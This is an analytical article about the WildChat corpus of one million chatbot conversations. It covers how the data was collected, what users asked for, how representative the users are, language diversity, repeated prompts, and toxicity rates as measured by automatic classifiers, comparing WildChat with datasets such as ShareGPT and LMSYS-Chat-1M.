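# What the WildChat paper found about chatbot use, toxicity and jailbreak attempts

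## How were the conversations collected, and what did people use the chatbot for?

WildChat is a public collection of about one million conversations that people held with OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and April 2024. Wenting Zhao, Xiang Ren and four colleagues at Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, presented it in *WildChat* (2024), a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Chatbots already had millions of users by then, but the companies that ran them kept the logs. Outsiders who wanted to study what people typed, or to train a chatbot on realistic requests, had to make do with substitutes. The paper compares WildChat with five:

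- Alpaca: 52,002 requests that a language model wrote.
- Dolly: 15,011 requests that experts wrote.
- Open Assistant: 46,283 conversations from a crowdsourcing project with 13,500 contributors.
- ShareGPT: 94,145 conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.
- LMSYS-Chat-1M: a million conversations from a public website where visitors tried out 25 different models.

The sizes of the first four come from *(InThe)WildChat*, an earlier draft by the same team, Zhao, Ren and colleagues. Only ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M record people using a chatbot of their own accord, and both are skewed. ShareGPT contains conversations that users thought worth sharing. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site that invited visitors to compare models. For that reason, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of how people ask chatbots for help with code, used WildChat instead.

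### From server logs to a dataset

The authors offered free use of a chatbot in return for the transcript. They set up two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts small web applications for the machine-learning community. Visitors needed no account, but before typing anything they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then a second pop-up saying that the data might be published. The server also recorded each visitor's IP address and request headers, the technical details that a browser sends with a request. The public files replace each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same address, and include an estimated country and region.

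The server stored a new log at every turn (one user message with the chatbot's reply), so a single long conversation produced several overlapping logs. In the 2023 draft, Zhao and colleagues dropped every log that formed the beginning of a longer one, which reduced 1,770,353 logs to 697,763 conversations. They then removed 15,262 conversations in which two user messages or two replies appeared in a row, and another 30,353 for which they had no record of consent.

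For the final version, the researchers linked 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations. They held back 14,743 of these for WildBench, a test of language models on difficult requests from real users, and released the other 1,039,785. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in about 76% of cases and GPT-4 in about 24%. The conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five conversations per address, and the most common countries were the United States, Russia and China.

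Before release the authors also ran software to strip out names, email addresses and other personal data, but it caught only some of them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a second, commercial detector over a sample of the released conversations, and it flagged personal information in more than 70% of queries. That figure is too high, because the detector counts the names of organisations and of people who may be characters in a story. But the team's manual checks also found email addresses and physical addresses, many of them belonging to real people. The WildChat authors later scrubbed the material the team reported.

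The reported size of WildChat depends on the version. The abstract that Zhao and colleagues submitted to ICLR gives 570,000 conversations, and the late-2023 draft gives 652,139. The final text gives 1,039,785 for the release, but also 1,009,245 in one place. Between the draft and the final release, the number of conversations grew by about 59%, while the number of IP addresses grew by only 7% from 191,256. If the team counted addresses the same way both times, most of the later growth came from existing users or a small number of very busy newcomers.

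A much larger release, WildChat-4.8M, followed in 2025. It runs to July 2025 and, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), adds newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o1. Its public part holds 3,199,860 conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million that classifiers had flagged as toxic. The release adds fewer new conversations than its name suggests. In preparing it for training, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found 330,778 duplicates and another 758,979 conversations that were already in the one-million release. About a million English conversations remained, and a filter for frequently repeated wording removed three quarters of those. Several of the studies below use this later release, so the duplicates, overlap and repeated wording matter when reading their results.

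### What people asked for

The WildChat paper reports that people mostly wanted help with writing. A classifier labeled 61.9% of conversations as assisting or creative writing, 13.6% as analysis and 6.7% as coding.

The classifier read only first turns written in English, which leaves out about half of the material. The larger problem is the breadth of the most common category, which includes both requests to correct a cover letter and requests for a vampire romance.

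Later studies looked more closely at what the category contains. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran its log-analysis tool over WildChat for *Clio* (2024) and found many requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Claude's own users had not made such requests on that scale. Fiction was a much larger part of the category. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini model to classify the English conversations by whether the user was asking for fiction, based on the first three turns. The model classified 195,271 of 573,453 conversations, or 34%, as fiction requests.

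That count looks accurate. The three authors labelled 300 conversations by hand. They agreed with 97% of the model's fiction labels, and the model found 94% of the conversations they had marked as fiction. But their definition of fiction is broad, and includes role-play, erotica, "what if" questions about television characters and anything else "not grounded in real-world facts". About half of the fiction was fanfiction, and about a quarter was sexually explicit.

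Estimates for coding vary more, mostly because the papers define it differently. *User Misconceptions* searched the one-million release for the formatting that chatbots put around program code and found it in 90,290 conversations, just under 9%. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) looked for code in the chatbot's replies in WildChat-4.8M and found it in 18.4% of conversations. *Clio* puts coding at 15–25% of conversations across WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The WildChat paper's 6.7% is the lowest of these estimates, perhaps because a classifier that assigns one label based on the opening message misses code that appears later or as part of another task.

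### Whom the conversations represent

The authors never presented their users as typical. The Allen Institute for AI warns on the project's page that a chatbot on Hugging Face mainly attracts developers and others connected with the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration. The paper also mentions links to the chatbot on Reddit, which could have brought in particular communities. Gupta and colleagues guess that users also included people who could not afford a subscription or who lived where ChatGPT was unavailable. The high rank of Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, fits the second guess.

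How often each person used the chatbot has turned out to matter at least as much as what kind of person used it. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw this early on, when they compared two samples of WildChat. In a random sample, writing stories was the most common task. In a sample with one conversation per IP address and no near-identical prompts, explanation was the most common, followed by information retrieval, code generation, text editing and writing stories.

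Gupta and colleagues first merged IP addresses from the same region that had sent very similar prompts, assuming they came from one person. They found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. They estimate about 10,000 users, which seems to mean users who asked for fiction. If so, about 200 people produced more than 150,000 conversations, an average of more than 750 each. One user returned to the same time-travel story about a news editor in more than 30 conversations. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in the English data fell from 34% to 7.1%.

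Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. A third of the English text in WildChat is fiction-related, which is the figure that matters to someone training a model on it. But it would be badly wrong to say that a third of people use chatbots for fiction, even on this one website. The paper's 61.9% may mislead in the same way, since it is also a share of conversations and doesn't show how few people might have had them.

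Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked beyond fiction to general use, comparing WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled 11,905 Copilot users who first appeared between April and September 2024 and included all 812,650 of their conversations. The sample had roughly equal numbers of people who had been active on one day, two days and so on up to fifty or more. They grouped these users into low activity (1–10 days), middle (11–25) and high (26 or more). They used the 4.8M release of WildChat and treated each hashed IP address as a user, excluding addresses that appeared to be shared networks, including every address with more than 161 conversations. They then used a language model to sort conversations from both datasets by subject and by the user's intent, such as looking up a fact or generating text.

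They compared the two services using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their common average. It is zero when the distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. The divergence between WildChat users and low-activity Copilot users was 0.34 for intent and 0.28 for subject. It fell to 0.26 and 0.19 for high-activity Copilot users. WildChat's users as a whole therefore behaved more like Copilot's high-activity users than its low-activity ones, though the resemblance was still not close.

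Among low-activity users, creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. Even among Copilot's high-activity users, the shares were only 6.4% for creative writing and 8.9% for programming.

Hicke and Tomlinson's filter should have removed most of the fiction enthusiasts, because few people with 750 conversations at one address would pass a limit of 161. The creative slant therefore appears to extend beyond a couple of hundred people. The filter is imperfect, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge, because a hashed IP address doesn't reliably identify one person. Someone whose address changes every few days appears as a series of occasional visitors, each with the habits of a heavy user, and people who share an address appear as one user. They therefore advise caution about their results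 on individual WildChat users, but consider the differences between the two services as a whole unaffected.

Copilot is also an unusual basis for comparison. It is part of a search engine, the sample covers only its English-language interface, and at the start of the study period 62.4% of its tasks were simple factual lookups. Part of the difference from WildChat arises because people use search engines and chatbots differently.

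A comparison with ChatGPT itself avoids that problem, and since 2025 one has been possible. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of messages from OpenAI's own logs, with an automated pipeline to protect privacy. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the scale: 1.5 million conversations, from a service with 700 million weekly users. The paper's broad task labels do not line up with OpenAI's categories, but *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well language models write step-by-step instructions, applied OpenAI's classification scheme to WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A selection of the results, in percent:

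| Type of request | ChatGPT | WildChat-4.8M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3 | 8.7 | 13.5 |
| Editing or critique of a text | 10.6 | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| How-to advice | 8.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Translation | 4.5 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Computer programming | 4.2 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
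| Writing fiction | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Data analysis | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.9 |

WildChat's users asked for fiction about four times as often as ChatGPT's and for programming about twice as often. They looked things up half as often and rarely asked about health. WildChat lacks the requests for everyday advice that people make to ChatGPT. All the types of use that OpenAI counts as writing add up to 35.1% for WildChat-4.8M and 28.1% for ChatGPT, so writing is a leading use on both services, and the paper was right to put it near the top.

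The exact ratios are less reliable, partly because Chatterji and colleagues classified messages, while *How2Everything* reports shares of conversations. The 6.0% for fiction is also probably too low, because the public WildChat-4.8M leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. Gupta and colleagues found that flag on 35% of fiction conversations in the first release, compared with 17% of all English ones. The later data also contain many prompts that no human typed as conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of prompts built on identical templates, for jobs such as translation or picking out names in a text, as if someone had connected the free chatbot to a program. They ended their main analysis at the end of August 2024 to avoid the worst of these spikes, which also keeps their comparison close to the period of the original release.

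Studies that include the later months are harder to interpret. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, labelled 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat-4.8M and found that 61.1% were about work, against 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures. They suggest that the gap may reflect a local pattern of use, but warn that the comparison is not controlled. Their samples from Canada (53.0%), the United States (51.0%), Britain (40.9%) and China (83.8%) are also above the global figure, which suggests that the gap has more to do with WildChat than with Australia. They also report that self-expression, a group that includes greetings and small talk, rose from under 10% of Australian conversations in most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025, and they interpret this as people growing more familiar with the chatbot. But conversations in the greetings category averaged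 1.05 turns, so very few users sent a second message, a pattern consistent with automated traffic.

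## Were the prompts more varied, multilingual and multi-turn than in other datasets?

Size was only part of the case for WildChat. In their draft, Zhao and colleagues claimed that it had the most diverse user prompts and the largest number of languages of the datasets they compared, and that it came closer than the others to real conversations, which often run over several turns. The basic statistics look like this:

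| Dataset | Conversations | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user message | Tokens per reply | Languages | Share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 1.00 | 20 | 65 | 1 | 100% |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 1.00 | 110 | 91 | 1 | 100% |
| Open Assistant | 46,283 | 2.34 | 33 | 212 | 11 | 56% |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.51 | 94 | 348 | 41 | 92% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 70 | 216 | 65 | 78% |
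| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 206 | 398 | 68 | 53% |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. WildChat's two token averages come from the draft, when the collection held 652,139 conversations, but the rest of its row describes the final release.

### Turns and length

ShareGPT has the most turns per conversation, and WildChat comes second with an average of 2.54. In 59% of WildChat conversations, the user sent one message and got one reply, so the other 41% must average about 4.8 turns. The 3.7% with more than ten turns contain at least 15% of all turns, so anything counted by turn, such as language, gives more weight to users who had long conversations.

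Zhao and colleagues read through examples and noticed that first messages were often too vague to answer properly, which gave people a reason to write again. One user typed only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which could be a question about the price, the paperwork or the engine. They did not count how many first messages were this vague. The second turn also did not always continue the first. One user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then asked in the same conversation for a web page written in PHP.

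The turn count can also be too low. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that some users in WildChat-4.8M pasted whole interaction histories into their first message, apparently to get around the limits of the service. The log records that message as one turn, even though the pasted exchange had several.

People tend to share a conversation once it has led somewhere, which favours long ones, so ShareGPT's higher average doesn't mean that WildChat's users were unusually brief. A newer collection, *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), has the same bias. It contains 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public between April 2023 and October 2025. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for web addresses in the format of shared links and used an automated browser to copy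 each page, including any sources or reasoning that the chatbot displayed.

These conversations average 4.62 turns, with a median of two. The service affects their length, as does the decision to share. ChatGPT conversations, which make up 72% of the total, average 5.28 turns, while those from Perplexity, which people use much like a search engine, average 1.41.

Yan and colleagues compare their average of 4.62 turns per conversation with 1.61 for WildChat, but the lower figure comes from WildChat-4.8M, which includes heavy automated traffic. The original WildChat averaged 2.54, so the shared conversations have 1.8 times as many turns, not 2.9 times. We can't tell from either collection how long an ordinary chat is, because people share conversations they are happy to show, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and WildChat's users knew they were being recorded.

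WildChat has a clearer lead in message length, with user messages more than twice as long as ShareGPT's. Part of that lead probably comes from how the paper measures length. It counts tokens, the pieces a language model splits text into, using the tokenizer from Llama-2, a Meta model trained mostly on English. That tokenizer tends to split Chinese and Russian text into more tokens than English text with the same meaning.

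A few very long messages also pull the average up. In the draft, the standard deviation is 603 tokens, almost three times the mean. For WildChat-4.8M, Yan and colleagues count a mean of 1,993 tokens per user message, with a standard deviation of 8,800. Hardly anyone types that much into a chat box, so most of this text is probably pasted documents and prompts that a program filled in.

### Languages

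English accounts for 53% of WildChat's turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. The authors used Lingua, an open-source program that guesses the language of a text, and counted a language only if it appeared in more than 100 user prompts. Some threshold like this is necessary because a program that mislabels one message in a thousand would make 2,600 errors in 2.6 million turns, many of them reporting languages that nobody used.

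But the number of languages depends heavily on the detection method. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a different detector, Polyglot, and reported 154 languages in *LMSYS-CHAT-1M*, where the WildChat paper reports 65. They also counted 35 in a somewhat larger version of Open Assistant, against 11 in the WildChat paper, and 96 in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, their website for comparing models. That last count is 28 higher than the one the WildChat paper reports for WildChat, which is about 30 times larger.

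A fixed threshold also favours large datasets. A language needs about 0.004% of WildChat's turns to be counted. If the same rule applied to Open Assistant, which has 108,341 turns, a language there needed 0.09%. Only LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about two million turns, is roughly comparable in size, and WildChat's count is three languages higher.

It's more informative to ask how evenly the turns are spread. Suppose someone draws two turns at random. The chance that both are in the same language is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of language $i$. For WildChat the three largest languages give

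$$0.53^2 + 0.13^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.31,$$

and the other three that the paper names (French, Spanish and German) add almost nothing. The same sum comes to 36% for Open Assistant, 61% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 85% for ShareGPT. It ignores matches among the languages that the authors lump together as "other", but these make up less than 14% of WildChat's turns in the draft. Even if they were all one language, they would add under two percentage points.

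This is much better evidence for the paper's claim than 68 languages against 65, and WildChat keeps its lead over the newer ShareChat. Yan and colleagues found 95 languages and call their distribution more balanced than those of earlier datasets. Yet 61.8% of their conversations are in English and 18.0% in Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%. That works out at a chance of about 42%. ShareChat has more languages, then, and a less even mix of them. (Yan and colleagues count by conversation and WildChat's authors by turn, which could shift the comparison a little.)

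English has a slightly larger share of WildChat when counted by conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found that 474,405 of the 826,319 conversations, or 57%, were in English in the part of the first release that no classifier had flagged as toxic. All these figures assign one language to each text, so they miss some mixing of languages within a text. For example, one prompt in the draft is a question in Chinese about how to write the introduction to a paper, with the word "introduction" left in English.

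### How varied were the prompts?

Variety is harder to measure than language, and the authors measured it indirectly. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on the first user messages from each dataset. (WildLlama, the chatbot they also trained on WildChat, is a different model.) They then tested how well each copy predicted the first messages in the other datasets. The idea is that if a model is trained on varied prompts, its training data will include something similar to most of the prompts in the other datasets.

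Their measure was the negative log-likelihood (NLL). In its usual form, for a prompt of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that foresaw every token with certainty would score zero, and higher scores mean worse predictions.

The test used a 2023 snapshot of WildChat, with 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for evaluation. The following averages, which don't include LMSYS-Chat-1M, are from Zhao and colleagues' draft. Each row is a copy of the model, and each column is a dataset it had to predict.

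| Trained on | Alpaca | Dolly | Open Assistant | ShareGPT | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2.24 | 3.66 | 8.42 | 11.11 | 10.87 |
| Dolly | 3.17 | 2.74 | 6.04 | 8.80 | 8.77 |
| Open Assistant | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 7.10 | 6.57 |
| ShareGPT | 3.12 | 3.14 | 3.80 | 5.23 | 7.61 |
| WildChat | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 5.91 | 5.18 |

In each column, the copy trained on that dataset has the lowest score, as expected. Among the four copies trained on other datasets, the WildChat copy has the lowest score on Open Assistant (3.28, with the ShareGPT copy next at 3.80) and on ShareGPT (5.91, with the Open Assistant copy next at 7.10). Its score is the worst of the four on Alpaca, and on Dolly it is better than only the Alpaca copy's.

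NLL is a logarithm, so a gap between two scores corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. Assuming natural logarithms, the gap of 1.19 on ShareGPT means that the WildChat copy typically gave the right token about 3.3 times the probability that its nearest rival did. On Alpaca, where the WildChat copy trailed by 0.16, the factor is less than 1.2. A large lead on ShareGPT and a small deficit on Alpaca are what we would expect if the paper's claim is right.

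One problem is that the paper does not report matching the training sets in size. A 70% split would give the WildChat copy about 456,000 prompts, if applied to the full draft collection, and the Dolly copy about 10,500. More training text usually helps a model predict, even if the text is not especially varied.

Dataset size can't explain every result in the table, though. Dolly is less than a third the size of Alpaca, but the Dolly copy does better than the Alpaca copy on Open Assistant, ShareGPT and WildChat. Open Assistant has half as many conversations as ShareGPT, but its copy predicts WildChat better, at 6.57 against 7.61.

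Open Assistant, the smaller dataset, probably prepared a model better for WildChat because 44% of its turns are in languages other than English, while ShareGPT is almost entirely English. If so, a second problem with the test is that it partly measures the mix of languages again. Repeating it with, say, 10,000 English prompts from each dataset would have separated the effect of subject variety from the effects of language and size.

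The highest scores are also suspect. Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each the same probability would score $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$. If the scores are per-token averages using natural logarithms, the copy trained on Alpaca did worse than uniform guessing on both ShareGPT and WildChat. Training on very short English requests may have damaged its handling of longer or non-English text, so a score of 11.11 is a poor measure of how narrow Alpaca's subjects are.

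The draft also reports a simpler measure that the final paper leaves out, the entropy of the words in the prompts. It rises as people use more different words and use them more evenly. For English prompts alone, WildChat scores 7.36, ShareGPT 7.30, Dolly 7.28, Open Assistant 7.23 and Alpaca 6.82. WildChat's lead over ShareGPT amounts to an effective vocabulary only about 5% larger. Word frequencies miss a great deal, including what the prompts are about, but limiting the comparison to English removes the effect of language, and most of WildChat's advantage over ShareGPT disappears.

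The WildChat paper also compared the datasets visually, using 10,000 first prompts sampled from each. It used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then used t-SNE, a method for drawing such data in two dimensions, to plot WildChat with each of the other datasets in turn. WildChat's points covered almost all of the other dataset's area and spread into areas where the other dataset had no points.

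Equal samples keep differences in dataset size from skewing the comparison, but a t-SNE plot is only suggestive. The method tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours and loses most other information. It spreads out dense groups, so the area a group fills doesn't measure how varied it is. The gaps between groups also mean little, and thousands of dots on a small plot can seem to overlap even when their prompts are not very similar.

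The extra areas are also ambiguous, because several hundred Russian prompts or several hundred near-copies of one prompt could form a separate cluster that no English dataset overlaps. Distances between the original embeddings would be firmer evidence. They would show whether each ShareGPT prompt is about as close to the nearest WildChat prompt as it is to the nearest other ShareGPT prompt.

### Repeated prompts

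Near-copies were common in WildChat. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a study that trained models to imitate users, counted seven-word sequences in the dataset's first messages and checked the most frequent ones by hand. One template appeared in up to 81,196 conversations, about 8% of the full one-million release. Removing near-duplicates left only 384,336 conversations.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* reports that exact copies of a whole conversation were rare in the first release, at 11,670 out of 837,989, or 1.4%. This figure understates how often prompts were repeated, because two people who paste in the same prompt will usually get different replies. The researchers then removed every English conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. This cut the English conversations from 474,405 to 301,396, a loss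 of 36%, compared with three quarters in WildChat-4.8M.

Near-duplicate conversations also appear in languages other than English. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash, a quick way of estimating how much two texts overlap, to remove near-duplicates from about 990,000 conversations in all languages, which left roughly 520,000.

None of these percentages is an exact count of templates, because in a collection this large more than 100 people might well independently type the same seven-word opening, such as "Can you help me write a letter". *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task* used a narrower rule for WildChat-4.8M. It removed a conversation if its first seven words occurred at least 50 times and its first twelve at least 15 times, or if the whole first message occurred at least 50 times.

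Even so, rules about wording miss some kinds of repetition. To exclude one prolific user's conversations, the same study had to remove every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*.

Whether to delete repeats depends on where they came from. If thousands of people copied a prompt from a forum, deleting every copy loses information about how people use chatbots. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compromises by grouping prompts by their first 100 characters and keeping at most five from each group. Prompts sent by programs are less interesting, and harder to limit by user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that the late spikes in WildChat-4.8M appear in the number of IP addresses as well as the number of conversations, so a cap on each address would let much of that traffic through.

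LMSYS-Chat-1M, the only other dataset of similar size, has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues noticed clusters of prompts that shared a template and may have been submitted by scripts, but they left the clean-up for later work. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) attempted that clean-up and kept only 295,000 of 777,000 English conversations. One message, "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", had appeared almost 1,000 times.

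LMSYS-Chat-1M lost 62% of its prompts under a much stricter rule, so the loss doesn't show that it is more repetitive than WildChat. The rule removed prompts that had the same first or last 25 characters, so two different questions would match if both began with "Can you explain to me how", which is exactly 25 characters long.

Repetition also affects the coverage test. The WildChat paper doesn't mention removing repeated prompts, so the same templates could have ended up in both its training and evaluation data. That would inflate the WildChat copy's score on its own dataset, and a very common template could distort the other copies' scores there too. The scores on Open Assistant and ShareGPT, where WildChat did best, don't have this weakness. WildChat also keeps its advantage in scale over the smaller datasets after filtering. The 301,396 English conversations that survived the seven-word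 rule are more than three times as many as ShareGPT has in all languages.

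## How much of the conversation was toxic, and how often did jailbreak prompts work?

The WildChat paper claims that its dataset has the richest variety of toxic conversations of the datasets it compares. Such conversations are useful for building and testing safety filters. The paper measures how common they are by running two automatic classifiers over the user messages and the replies.

OpenAI's Moderation API flags text as sexual, violent, hateful, harassing or about self-harm. Detoxify, an open-source model trained on online comments, scores text from 0 to 1 for obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on someone's identity and explicit sexual content. The WildChat paper counts text that Detoxify scores above 0.1 as toxic.

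| Flagged by | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Either | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

At least one of the two tools flagged about one user message in ten, or roughly 276,000 messages in the final release. Both tools flagged 3.73% of user messages, which is only 36% of the messages that either one flagged. For replies, the overlap is 38%. The 3.73% is still far more than chance would produce, since tools that flagged messages independently would both flag about 0.5% of user messages ($0.0812 \times 0.0605$).

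The WildChat paper concludes, from a manual check, that most messages flagged by only one tool were toxic, but it doesn't say how many were read or how many were false alarms. Readers who trust that check can use the 10.46% figure, which counts messages flagged by either tool. Counting only messages that both tools flagged gives about a third of that figure.

The choice of tool also affects whether users or the chatbot appear more toxic. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged twice as many user messages as replies, while Moderation flagged only 17% more. Yan and colleagues found a similar difference between the tools in ShareChat, their collection of publicly shared conversations. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns and 1.6% of replies, while Moderation flagged 2.9% and 3.2%. The researchers think the tools are probably calibrated differently for the way users and chatbots write.

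### Comparison with other datasets

For the comparison with other datasets, the WildChat authors used Moderation alone. The table adds ShareChat as a more recent example.

| Dataset | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| Open Assistant | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
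| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

The figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a sample of only 1,000. If those were 1,000 independent messages, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way, so sampling error would be unlikely to explain WildChat's higher toxicity rate for user messages. It could explain the gap for replies, which is about one point.

Alpaca and Dolly have almost no toxic requests because a language model wrote Alpaca's and experts wrote Dolly's. WildChat's users were anonymous and wrote for themselves. People who publish conversations probably leave out embarrassing ones, which may explain why ShareChat's toxicity rate for users is half of WildChat's. But ShareGPT also consists of shared conversations, and its rate is 18 times lower than ShareChat's. Part of that gap could come from changes to the Moderation tool, which OpenAI updates from time to time. Zheng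 and colleagues already distinguished between two versions in 2023.

### What the flagged messages contained

Most of the toxic material was sexual. The WildChat paper reports that 88.51% of the user turns flagged by Moderation contained sexual content, but its appendix implies a higher share. The appendix lists sexual content in 5.93% of all user turns, which would be 98% of the 6.05% flagged in the final dataset. Zhao and colleagues' draft used a smaller dataset, in which 6.70% of user turns were flagged, and 5.93% is 88.51% of that total. The reported percentage, and perhaps the appendix breakdown too, therefore seems to describe the draft's dataset. Both shares are higher than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Moderation found sexual content in 62% of the flagged conversations and harassment in 39%.

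Gupta and colleagues' counts show that 67,744 of the 94,870 English conversations flagged for toxicity (71%) were requests for fiction. Only 7% of the English conversations that weren't requests for fiction were flagged.

The headline toxicity rate therefore includes requests that many people wouldn't call toxic, such as one for an explicit story about two adults, although a company making a product for schools would want to filter these out. The rate may also depend on a few people, because a small group of users produced most of the fiction. A toxicity rate per user would show whether it does, but the WildChat paper gives its rates per turn.

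Other kinds of harm hardly appear in these figures, because neither tool has a category for them. *sharetrawl* (2026), a collection of 244,484 shared conversations that builds on ShareChat, used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to look for a wider range of harms. The model flagged 6.15% of the conversations, and found misinformation in 84% of those and sexual content in only 13%. These percentages shouldn't be applied to WildChat, because they are a model's judgements without human labels to support them, and a third of the conversations come from Grok. But a search for misinformation in WildChat could well find a good deal that Detoxify and Moderation missed.

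### The fall in toxic replies

Zhao and colleagues also plotted toxicity rates by month, from April to November 2023. In April and May, the share of toxic replies was higher than the share of toxic user messages. After June, the share of toxic replies dropped sharply and stayed below the users' rate.

OpenAI had updated its models on 27 June. The draft lists the update only as a suspected cause of the drop, while the final paper attributes the drop to it. The evidence is the timing. The pattern does fit a more cautious model, because toxic replies fell relative to toxic requests, and a change in the audience alone would normally lower both rates. But the monthly totals can't rule out that users started asking for milder things that still triggered a flag.

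Many WildChat users pasted in identical prompts, and some of these prompts recur over several months. A better test would be to compare replies to the same prompt before and after 27 June. Fewer toxic replies after that date would be much stronger evidence that the model had changed.

The WildChat paper also reports that the two monthly rates tended to rise and fall together, and suggests that refusals discourage users from sending more toxic prompts. Yan and colleagues similarly found that, on all five services in ShareChat, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly). This is weak evidence about refusals, because the simplest explanation is that people who ask for explicit text often get it.

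### How far to trust the counts

The 0.1 threshold for Detoxify is low, and Zhao and colleagues set it by hand after initial experiments. A different threshold could change the rate a lot. *sharetrawl* used a threshold of 0.5 and flagged 1.69% of turns. With Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, it flagged 4.80% of the same number of turns, nearly three times as many. Yan and colleagues kept the 0.1 threshold to make their results more comparable with WildChat's, but this doesn't show that the threshold is right.

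Even Detoxify's multilingual version was trained on only seven languages, and Chinese, the second most common language in WildChat, isn't one of them. A low score on a Chinese message is therefore very weak evidence that the message wasn't toxic, and the 8.12% for user turns is probably too low for that part of the data. Yan and colleagues dropped the languages that Detoxify doesn't support, which left 72.9% of their turns.

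Moderation also misses many toxic messages. Zheng and colleagues collected 110 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M that an earlier version of the tool had not flagged, labelled them by hand, and judged most of them toxic. On these messages, a newer version scored 0.36 on F1, a measure that combines how many flags are correct with how many toxic messages the tool finds. A perfect score is 1, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test was deliberately hard because it used messages that the earlier version had mostly got wrong, so the 0.36 score is a poor guide to how the tool performs on ordinary messages.

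*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides a fairer test, using a random sample of English prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an openly available chatbot. Four researchers labelled the prompts after another classifier had set aside those that were almost certainly harmless. They judged 7.18% of 10,166 prompts to be toxic. When Moderation flagged a prompt, it was right 84.3% of the time, but it found only 11.7% of the toxic ones. It flagged 10.5% of the prompts that the researchers had marked as jailbreak attempts.

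These error rates don't carry over to WildChat. If they did, the true share of toxic user messages would be

$$6.05\% \times \frac{0.843}{0.117} \approx 44\%,$$

which is hard to believe. Moderation must find a larger share of the toxic messages in WildChat, presumably because sexual stories use explicit words, while many of the prompts in ToxicChat were polite questions with an ugly premise.

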